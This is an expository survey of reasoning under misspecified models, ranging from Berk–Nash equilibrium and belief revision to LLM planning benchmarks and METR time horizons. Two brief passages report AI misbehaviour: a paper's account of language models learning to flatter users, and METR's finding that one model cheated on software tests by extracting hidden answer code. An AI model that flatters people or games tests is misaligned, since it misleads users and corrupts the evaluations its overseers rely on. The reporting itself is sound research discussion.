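K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) dₓ(θ)

where σ(x) is how often the agent takes action x, and dₓ(θ) is the divergence between what really follows x and what θ predicts. An action the agent never takes has a weight of zero, so evidence puts no limit on what it believes about that action. A driver who wrongly thinks the hill road takes six hours will never use it and never find out. One trip would correct her.

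Behaviour is in a Berk–Nash equilibrium when it is the best choice given the agent's beliefs and those beliefs are the closest to the truth by this measure. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of such learners settles down, it settles into a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

One of their examples is an instructor who praises or criticises students after a first performance. Each student's two performances are independent, and the feedback has no effect. The instructor believes that the second performance equals the first plus an effect of the feedback and some noise. She mostly criticises poor performances, and an average performance usually follows, so criticism appears to help. Praise appears to do harm for the same reason. She therefore starts criticising some above-average students too, and as the penalty for insincere feedback falls to zero, she ends up criticising everyone. More experimenting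 would not correct her belief, because she already tries both kinds of feedback and sees every result. Her model leaves out regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

An agent with a wrong model can also switch back and forth between actions. Esponda and Pouzo describe a seller who can charge 2 or 10. On average she sells 34 units at the low price, earning 68, and 2 units at the high price, earning 20. She assumes that demand follows a straight line, but the lines she considers don't include the correct one. While she charges 2, her best-fitting line predicts 10 sales at the high price, which would earn 100, so she raises the price. Her sales then collapse and she lowers it again. In the only equilibrium, she charges the high price one time in 36, earning less on average than she would at the low price, and her beliefs never become accurate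 enough for her to stop.

None of these agents suspects that its model is wrong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that in Esponda and Pouzo's theory, only the outside analyst considers that possibility. The agents therefore never take the first step in questioning an assumption, which is to consider that it could be false.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to language models in *Epistemic Traps*. In their account, a model that cannot distinguish approval from accuracy may learn to flatter users, and the feedback it then receives supports its belief that flattery is right. They report that experiments on six model families match their predictions, and they call such failures structural necessities. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because their main theorem concerns a learner whose beliefs converge on the best fit to its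 own experience, and a match in behaviour is weak evidence that a trained network works that way.

### Checking predictions against data

The driver's comparison of 50 places with an expected 60 is a simple form of model checking. Gelman and Shalizi, building on the work of George Box and other statisticians, argue that model checking is essential to Bayesian practice even though it lies outside Bayes' rule. The analyst fits a model, uses it to simulate many new datasets, and chooses a summary T, such as the number of places in 100 mornings. If T for the real data would be very unusual among the simulations, the model has a problem. The analyst can discover this without a rival model, just as physicists around 1900 knew that Newtonian physics had problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics.

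Gelman and Shalizi describe how this worked in a study of income and voting in the United States. Gelman and his colleagues began with a model in which states differed in how Republican they were, but income had the same effect in every state. Graphs showed that the model's curves fit the survey data poorly. They then let the effect of income vary by state, and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. When they later added ethnic groups, that model failed too, and they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

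A check finds only errors that affect its summary. Suppose the ferry has room on 60% of mornings overall but is always full on market days. The driver's total will look right however long she counts, and she will notice the pattern only if she thinks to sort her record by day. Some statisticians also argue that checks of this type miss too many errors. But every simplified model fails some check given enough data, so the agent also has to judge whether a misfit matters for its plan. In the voting study, people made these judgements and thought of the better models. An automatic check could have flagged the misfit, but it would not have provided the idea that the effect of income varies by state.

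### Rules for revising beliefs

Logicians have studied what an agent should do once it accepts something it used to deny. The main theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets it out. An agent's beliefs are a set K of sentences together with everything that follows from them. To revise K by a new sentence p, the agent first removes enough to stop believing "not p" and then adds p and its consequences. The result should satisfy six postulates:

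- *Success*: the new set contains p.
- *Consistency*: the new set has no contradictions, unless p itself is contradictory.
- *Inclusion*: it contains nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs together with p.
- *Vacuity*: if the old beliefs do not contradict p, the agent simply adds p and its consequences.
- *Closure*: it contains everything that follows from it.
- *Extensionality*: logically equivalent sentences lead to the same result.

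These postulates rule out less than they seem to. Suppose a driver believes that a bridge is open and that she will arrive at five if it is open, so she also believes that she will arrive at five. She then learns that the bridge is closed. The postulates require her to give up the belief that it is open, but they allow her to keep believing that she will arrive at five, because K does not record which beliefs she inferred from which. They also allow her to give up all her earlier beliefs except logical truths and what follows from the closure.

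Gärdenfors narrowed the choice by ranking beliefs according to their entrenchment, or how useful they are in reasoning. The agent gives up the least entrenched beliefs first, so it usually keeps a general law and drops a single fact. This is sensible when the general belief is true. But "the company runs one of two boats" is also a general belief, and a driver who follows the ranking may doubt many of her observations before she doubts it.

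AGM also puts too few constraints on a series of revisions. According to *Dynamics of Beliefs*, an AGM revision by p amounts to ranking possible situations by plausibility and moving to the most plausible ones in which p is true. The postulates do not determine what the ranking should be afterwards. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added rules for this in the 1990s. If the driver learns that the bridge is closed, all the closed-bridge situations may become more plausible relative to the open-bridge ones, but their order among themselves must stay the same. So if she thought flooding was a more likely cause of a closure than repairs, she should still think so.

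All these rules assume that the agent already has p, can express it in its language, and has good reason to accept it. A driver who has never thought of a third boat cannot revise her beliefs by the sentence "the third boat is running" until someone mentions it. Success is the most disputed postulate because it requires an agent to believe whatever it receives, whether or not it has good reason to. The language models in *AGM-Bench* usually adopted the new sentence but often changed more of their beliefs than they needed to.

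### Becoming aware of a new possibility

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 for the moment when an agent learns of a possibility it had never considered. They call it reverse Bayesianism. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) writes it as

π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

where π₀ and π₁ are the probabilities before and after the discovery, and E and F are any two events the agent already knew about. Suppose the driver gives 95% to the bridge being open and 5% to its being closed. She then hears that it is sometimes open in one direction only, and gives this 20%. The other two shrink to 76% and 4%, so open is still 19 times as likely as closed. The rule does not determine the 20%.

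Keeping the old ratio is not always right, either. In the model in *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), a discovery can make an agent less certain, because it is unsure how to interpret the new idea, or more certain, because it has learned something about its own ignorance. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) discusses another difficulty, that the person who mentions a possibility may have a motive. If a ferry ticket seller tells the driver that the bridge sometimes closes to westbound traffic, the driver has a reason to reconsider the other probabilities too, because the seller has an interest in selling tickets.

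The agent also needs its old records. An agent with a correct list of hypotheses can discard its history and keep only its belief state, but if the list is wrong, the history may be the only way to judge a new hypothesis. The driver's record of 50 places in 100 mornings favours the third boat over the large one by about 8 to 1, but she cannot work this out if she remembers only that she was sure of the large boat. She also needs the dates to test the idea about market days. Compaction can discard this kind of detail.

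An agent can also expect to be surprised. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes that Karni and Vierø extended their approach in 2017 to agents that are aware of being unaware. Such an agent can assign a probability to discovering something new without knowing what it will be, and that probability may be a reason to carry spare fuel or keep better records.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

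An agent could also make its hypotheses less specific. The ferry driver might claim only that there is room for her on at least 40% of mornings. This is true of the third boat, even though she has never considered that boat. Such a hypothesis corresponds to a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions. The agent judges each action by its expected result under the worst distribution in the set. The driver's worst case is 40%, at which the ferry averages 4.7 hours, so she takes the detour, which is the right decision at the true rate of 50%.

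Robust decision processes use the same worst-case rule with a set that the designer supplies. In the problem that Kosoy and Pathak study, the agent must also learn which set is right. It repeatedly chooses an option and sees the outcome, while an adversary picks any outcome distribution that the true hypothesis allows. The agent's regret is the gap between its total reward and the total that the best option would guarantee under the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm for a special case in which rewards and constraints are linear. Its regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average regret per round tends to zero. Several small generalisations are NP-hard, so they almost certainly have no efficient exact algorithm. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which introduced the problem, left the extension to planning over many states for later work.

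Infra-Bayesianism is a broader theory of the same type. It separates ordinary uncertainty, which an agent can average over, from Knightian uncertainty, for which it has no grounds to assign probabilities. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) builds a small working version and tests it on a choice between two options. One pays off 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying option also occasionally loses 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world and plans for the worse case.

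When 99% of worlds were risky, an ordinary Bayesian agent that put the risk at 1% suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for both the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent that correctly put the risk at 99%. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

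This experiment tests a badly wrong probability more than a missing hypothesis, since both agents' hypotheses included the risky world from the start. An infra-Bayesian agent with no hypothesis that included the trap would have had no reason to avoid it. Kosoy and Pathak's guarantee similarly requires at least one of the agent's partial hypotheses to be true. Vaguer hypotheses are more likely to be true, but they give weaker guarantees. If the third boat had room on 80% of mornings, the driver with the 40% floor would still take the detour, losing more than an hour a trip, and would have no incentive to find out how often the boat had room.

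### The qualification problem and late surprises

McCarthy, who devised the helicopter and sea-monster objections to the river-crossing puzzle, argued that a planner cannot avoid all this by listing everything its plan depends on, because no such list can be complete. Even using a rowboat requires that the oars and rowlocks be present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and however long the list grows, anyone can add another condition. He called this the qualification problem.

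Unlikely problems that a plan ignores can together make it likely to fail. If a plan depends on 1,000 independent conditions, each 99.9% likely to hold, the probability that all hold is 37%. But checking each condition for one minute would take nearly 17 hours, and each check would depend on further conditions, such as a working telephone.

McCarthy's answer, in *Circumscription*, was a formal rule for assuming that an agent has all the relevant facts. He noted that a program could act on the rule's conclusions at once or first look for facts that might change the plan. In his notes of the same period, *Some remarks suggested by work on circumscription but not about it* (1980), he imagined a simpler division of labour, in which having a boat is enough, while the program is planning, for it to plan to go by boat.

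This suggests that an agent does not need to list its assumptions. It can plan as if everything will go normally, watch what happens, and think again when something surprises it. For many tasks this is the best policy. A driver who can easily turn round at a blocked road gains nothing by worrying about it beforehand. But the policy only works if the surprise comes while the agent can still respond.

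Sometimes an agent sees nothing surprising until the disaster itself. In Aryal and colleagues' experiment, each uneventful use of the trapped option was slight evidence that it was safe, and the clear evidence that it was not was the loss of 1,000 points. In other cases the evidence builds up too slowly. The ferry driver would typically need 216 mornings for the shortfall to reach three standard deviations, and by then she would have lost 54 hours.

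An agent whose model is wrong may also see nothing that surprises it. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* that robots which replan only when events differ from expectations have trouble with silent failures. A robot asked for a chicken burger may find a beef one, heat it and serve it without any step going wrong, so that only the person eating it would notice the mistake.

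Their system, HUME, tries to deal with this by using a language model to generate new hypotheses. If the robot needs a plate but has no record of one, the language model may generate the hypothesis that there is one in the fridge. It also specifies a condition for testing the hypothesis, such as the robot being at the fridge with the door open. A planner then places the tests among the steps of the task. If a test fails, the language model generates another hypothesis, using a record of earlier failures to avoid repeats.

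HUME can therefore generate new hypotheses, which the update formula, the belief-revision rules and credal sets cannot. But it does so by looking for what is missing from the robot's knowledge, given the goal. If the robot's map wrongly records a beef burger as chicken, nothing is missing, so this search does not prompt the language model to generate the hypothesis that the label is wrong. The system also treats any hypothesis without a test condition as true.

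## Planning tests in which the rules are given

Researchers can study planning on its own by giving the planner a complete and true description of the world, so that it only has to work out what follows. In about three years, language models went from failing simple problems on these tests to rivalling the best specialised planning programs. The scores are little evidence of whether a model would doubt a false description.

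### Planning problems in PDDL

Most of these tests use the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, a standard notation for the problems that classical planners solve. Each problem consists of two files. The domain file lists the kinds of facts that can hold and the actions available. The task file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. In the basic language, any fact that the task file doesn't list is false at the start.

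In Blocksworld, the best-known domain, a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, give the action for picking up a block, which looks like this in simplified notation:

```
pick-up(x)
  needs:    clear(x), on-table(x), hand-empty
  adds:     holding(x)
  removes:  clear(x), on-table(x), hand-empty
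```

A block is clear if nothing is on top of it. The hand can pick up block x only if x is clear and on the table, and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand holds x, and those three facts are no longer true. The hand can also put a block down, stack it on another block or unstack it.

*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a red block is on a blue block and a yellow block is beside them. The goal is to reverse the order of the red and blue blocks. A correct plan is to unstack the red block, put it down, pick up the blue block and stack it on the red one.

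A validator is a program that checks such a plan. It starts with the facts in the task file, confirms that they meet the first action's requirements, applies that action's additions and removals, and repeats this for each later action. At the end it checks whether the goal holds. If the plan left out putting red down, the validator would reject it at "pick up blue" because the hand would not be empty. A validator can check any plan, regardless of its source, without a model answer. Checking takes one pass through the plan, while finding a plan may take a long search because even ten blocks can form about 59 million arrangements.

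### The claim that language models cannot plan

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models, in 2023. Its Blocksworld problems are small, with at most five blocks and shortest plans of at most 16 steps, but the models of the time did badly on them. Bohnet and colleagues cite later results from the same group in which GPT-4 solved 40% of such problems, but only 4% of a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. The disguised version replaces words such as "stack" with unrelated ones but keeps the same logic, so a classical planner does equally well on both. The gap in GPT-4's results suggested that it relied more on familiar words than on the rules.

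Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that language models cannot plan unaided and proposed pairing them with external verifiers. The model generates a plan, the verifier returns any errors it finds, and the model tries again. In the GPT-4 experiments, a perfect verifier raised the score from 40% to 87% on ordinary Blocksworld, but only from 4% to 8% on the disguised version. When GPT-4 criticised its own plans instead, it scored 55% on the ordinary version and 0% on the disguised one. Its main weakness as a critic was approving plans that didn't work.

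Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind got much better results from self-critique by making the model imitate a validator. Their prompt contains the domain file and tells the model to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check whether they hold, and write out the resulting state. If the model judges the plan wrong, it reads the failed plan and the critique before trying again, up to ten times. On Blocksworld with three to five blocks, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 49.8% to 85.5%. Taking a majority vote among five critiques raised it to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with a perfect checker. On Mystery Blocksworld, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 37.8%. A perfect checker did no better there, so the remaining difficulty was producing a correct plan.

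On problems with three to seven blocks, self-critique raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%, and most of the gain came from the detailed instructions. Accuracy was 74.4% without the domain file in the critique prompt, 64% without the three-part instructions as well, and 57.5% when the prompt also omitted the instruction to verify each action, so the critique then had almost no effect. This kind of self-critique checks a plan against the rules. If the domain file contained a false rule, a model that followed the instructions perfectly would approve plans that relied on it.

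*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the pairing of language models with external programs. In its system, a language model translates a request in ordinary language into PDDL, a classical planner solves it, and the model repairs its translation using a validator's error reports. On four PlanBench tests, GPT-5.4 alone scored between 7.3% and 49.3%, and the combined system scored between 90% and 100%. Gemini-3-flash scored about 97% with or without the planner.

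The low GPT-5.4 scores are hard to interpret because the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on its own on the same tests. Settings such as how much the model reasoned before answering may explain part of the difference. The planner's guarantee applies only to the translated problem, so if the model mistranslates the request, the planner may return a correct solution to a different problem.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

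In June 2025, a group at Apple renewed the argument that language models cannot plan. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The tests used four puzzles that can be made steadily larger. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

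Accuracy fell to almost zero above a certain size in every puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks, which need 255 moves. The models also began to write less reasoning near that point, although they had plenty of room for more. Including the solution method in the prompt made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

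Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests were at fault. In one puzzle, similar to McCarthy's missionaries and cannibals, pairs of actors and agents cross a river. With a boat for three, it has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the Apple group included such cases and marked every model as failing them. Lawsen also argued that models were cutting long lists of moves short. When he asked several models for a program that prints the 32,767-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he acknowledged that he had run too few trials for firm statistics. By his own estimate, the models' output limits left room for at least 12 disks, so the limits could not explain failures at eight or nine, and he suggested that the models were stopping early rather than running out of room.

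In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that output limits were not the main cause of failure. It used only the Tower of Hanoi because that puzzle has a solution at every size. Lawsen's objection had much more support on the river puzzle. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues set only solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

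Some of the river failures occurred on solvable puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the Apple study, failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The evidence suggests that these models knew a method for the Tower of Hanoi but made mistakes in carrying it out over hundreds of moves. That weakness matters for planning, but it is narrower than an inability to reason.

The impossible river puzzles also accidentally tested whether a model would question its instructions. Asking for a solution implied that one existed, but for six pairs there was none. A model that pointed this out received the same mark as one that listed illegal moves. Lawsen argues that the scoring penalised models for correctly recognising the problem, though he does not say how many did.

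### Language models against classical planners

The strongest evidence that language models can plan comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The tasks were far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model received the two PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. The validator VAL checked its plans. Three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task.

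Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and Scorpion Maidu, the best of the classical planners, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, one more than LAMA, a widely used planner. Among older models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name in the files with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 of these renamed tasks and GPT-5 solved 152. The classical planners' results did not change, because those planners do not use the names' meanings.

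| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld: restacking blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack: serving sandwiches | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile: painting floor patterns | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic: running a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers: directing planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
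| Sokoban: pushing boxes | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner: collecting and using tools | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport: delivering packages | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is small and depends on the mix of domains. It did best where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Childsnack and Spanner. It trailed Scorpion Maidu in Miconic, Sokoban and Transport, and solved only about half as many Rovers tasks. Using the best of the three classical planners in each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than any language model did.

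A model might also do well on disguised tasks by recognising them. Gemini's visible reasoning shows that it often identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, but never the other four domains. With the disguise, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been larger in the domains it didn't recognise. The visible reasoning may not show every case of recognition, but memory of particular domains still doesn't easily explain this result. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its successes under the disguise, so it depended more on the names.

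Some of the models' plans were very long, including one of 1,729 steps that GPT-5 found in the lift domain. A single illegal step would have invalidated it. But the models used far more computing power than the classical planners, which run on one processor core and typically finish within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips.

Any valid plan counted as a success, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the goal from scratch, which always works but can take many more moves than necessary. Finding a shortest plan is harder, and Corrêa and colleagues report that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at it. Some classical planners can also guarantee that their plan is the shortest, or that no plan exists. A validator that only checks whether plans are valid cannot confirm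 either claim in a language model's output.

### Is step-by-step reasoning greedy?

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary step-by-step reasoning is the wrong kind of procedure for long plans. In their account, a model that reasons one step at a time follows a greedy policy, which means it scores each available action by how good the next step looks and takes the one with the highest score.

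They prove that such a policy can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose a driver judges two roads only by their first mile. She takes the smoother road, which is a dead end, instead of the rougher one that leads to her destination. The value of reaching the destination can be as large as one likes, so there is no limit to how much she can lose. Keeping several candidate routes, a method called beam search, doesn't remove the problem. If she keeps the three best-looking routes and there are four smooth dead ends, she discards the right road at the first fork. Looking one step further ahead solves both examples, but for any fixed limit on how far the agent looks, there are problems in which the reward lies just beyond it.

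Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments on knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts. The agent answers a question by following links from one fact to the next, and the part of the graph it receives always contains a path to the answer. They measured how often the agent's first move was a trap, a move that scored well immediately but led to a bad outcome. They also recorded the step at which the agent made its first error and how often it recovered.

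| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Short lookahead | FLARE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First move is a trap | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovery after first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

FLARE, their remedy, simulates several possible continuations, three steps deep by default, and has a language model grade each one as a whole. It uses the grades to revise its estimates of how good each first move is, takes only the best first move, and then plans again from the new position. On the hardest set of questions, it raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 71.8%. When the experimenters forced every method to start with the correct move, the differences in performance disappeared, which supports the claim that early mistakes cause most of the failures.

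The proofs apply to any agent that chooses actions by a short-sighted score, but they do not show that a language model reasons this way. If each action's score accurately reflected everything that would follow from it, taking the highest-scoring action would be the best policy, as in the value equations for decision processes. A model can also look ahead by writing out the consequences of several moves before choosing one. In the knowledge-graph experiments, the single-step method was greedy by design, and the models were LLaMA 3.1 and versions of GPT-4o, which predate reasoning models with long chains of thought.

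In Wang and colleagues' own tests in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, an agent using the standard step-by-step method succeeded 61.3% of the time and FLARE 77.8%. A model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE's search. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, models found plans of several hundred steps without any outside search, which is also hard to reconcile with a purely greedy procedure. The argument from greed explains the older agents well, but it doesn't establish a limit on language models in general.

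### Adding one sentence to the rules

The standard domains are decades old, so models may score well partly because they are familiar with them. Huang and colleagues took problems from Blocksworld and from a domain in which the solver walks through a house to find a coin, and added one sentence to each problem. In the example with the red, blue and yellow blocks, the extra sentence might require the solver to move the yellow block immediately after the red one. Another sentence forbids stacks more than one block high, which makes the goal impossible.

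These additions often halved the success rate. Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model tested, lost around 30%. Translating the problem into PDDL for a classical planner had protected models against disguised names, but adding the extra sentence cut performance on disguised problems by two thirds or more. Corrêa and colleagues' tasks were much larger but kept the standard rules, so a high score on them is limited evidence that a model can handle unusual requirements.

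Some of the added sentences correct the description. The problem first places red on blue, and the added sentence then puts all three blocks on the table. The solver has to drop the old fact and the two moves that depended on it (unstacking red and putting it down). This tests, on a small scale, whether the solver can revise a belief and change its plan. But the solver receives the correction in plain words, before it has acted and from a source it has every reason to trust, so it doesn't have to notice the error itself. Results for the different types of added sentence were too mixed to show whether such corrections are especially difficult.

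### When the description is true by design

A validator such as VAL checks a plan only against the PDDL files. If the files listed a bridge as open while the real bridge was closed, VAL would accept a plan to drive across it. Such a mismatch cannot arise in these tests because the files define the world.

The solver can therefore trust everything it reads and has no reason to check any of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245 solved tasks don't show how well it detects false assumptions, or whether it can detect them at all. Better planning could even make a false description more harmful, because an agent that can plan a thousand steps can also base every step on the same mistake. To measure whether an agent would find the mistake, researchers have to hide some of the rules or make the world differ from what the agent believes.

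## How success falls as tasks grow longer

Agents succeed less often as tasks grow longer. Unlike a model in a formal planning test, an agent has to carry out its plan as well as write it, and a long task gives it more chances to go wrong. In many failed runs, the agent adopts a false belief early and keeps it despite later evidence against it. The simplest explanation for the decline, that small, unrelated errors accumulate, fits the measurements poorly.

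### Independent errors

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The probability that it completes 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the number of steps H that an agent with step accuracy p can complete with probability s:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

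An agent with 99% accuracy on each step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% gives it the same chance on a task ten times longer, at 693 steps, even though an improvement of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of short tasks.

In real runs, agents can repair some of their errors, so an error doesn't always ruin the task. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had recovered from one error recovered unaided from 56.8% of later ones. If the agent with 99% accuracy repaired that share of its errors, its success rate over 100 steps would rise from 37% to about 65%. Agents in the study recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type as the earlier one, and from 47.5% of the others. They may have learned from the earlier recovery, or some types of error may be easier to repair.

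Errors are also often related. Suppose an agent reads the dates in a data file as day first when they are month first. Every later step may be correct given this assumption, but the results will still be wrong. If a plan depends on one assumption that is false 10% of the time, and the agent makes no other errors, the plan succeeds 90% of the time whether the task has 10 steps or 1,000. Length still matters because longer plans usually depend on more assumptions, and an agent that discovers a false one late has more work to redo.

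### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long skilled people take to complete it. It gives each model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the model's success rate against human completion time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. A three-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people three hours, and the model itself may take much more or less time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives the examples of training a classifier, which takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model, which takes about four hours.

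METR publishes its estimates on a regularly updated page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In January 2026, version 1.1 of its test suite increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The table gives some of METR's estimates up to June 2026. The first five are from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the other two are from The Decoder.

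| Model | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 to over 270 hours |

The last three estimates are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. As Lee explains, METR's estimates require some tasks that a model can solve and some that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so solving one more of them raises a model's success rate on such tasks by 20 percentage points. METR therefore considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

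The choice of analysis also affects horizon estimates more when few tasks remain unsolved. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. METR had described the expanded task suite as nearly saturated in its February 2026 progress report.

GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate depends on how METR counts attempts in which the model cheated, and The Decoder reports that METR considers none of the resulting values reliable. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

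METR has since turned to other tasks. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided a broader update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite. The update reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement. For example, when models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.

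Time horizons are limited evidence about whether an agent can question its assumptions. Lee points out that most of the original tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. An agent that misunderstands a piece of software can often run it and see an error message straight away. It rarely has to consider whether the task description is wrong.

### Testing a constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed explaining time horizons with a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the minutes a human would need. Its success rate then halves every time the task grows by a fixed length, the agent's half-life. This is the formula for independent errors, with minutes in place of steps. The model predicts that the 80% horizon will be ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon.

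METR's measured 80% horizons are well below those Ord's model predicts. On METR's original task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, from which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes, which is 0.09 times the 50% horizon. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, quotes METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.18. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5.

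One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose a model's success rate halves with every 30 minutes of task length on half of the tasks, and with every 20 hours on the other half. Its 80% horizon is 21 minutes and its 50% horizon is 1 hour 58 minutes, so the ratio between them is the same as GPT-5's. Each group has a constant failure rate, but the combined success rate falls quickly at first and then slowly. Any mixture of different constant failure rates gives a ratio below 0.32.

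Some failures may also be unrelated to length. If 16% of tasks at every length fail this way, and the rest follow Ord's model, the ratio is 0.09, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5. Unclear instructions and faulty scoring could cause such failures, and METR modified or removed tasks with these faults when it revised the suite. A false assumption at the start could also cause them, since an agent may be as likely to misunderstand a ten-minute task as a ten-hour one.

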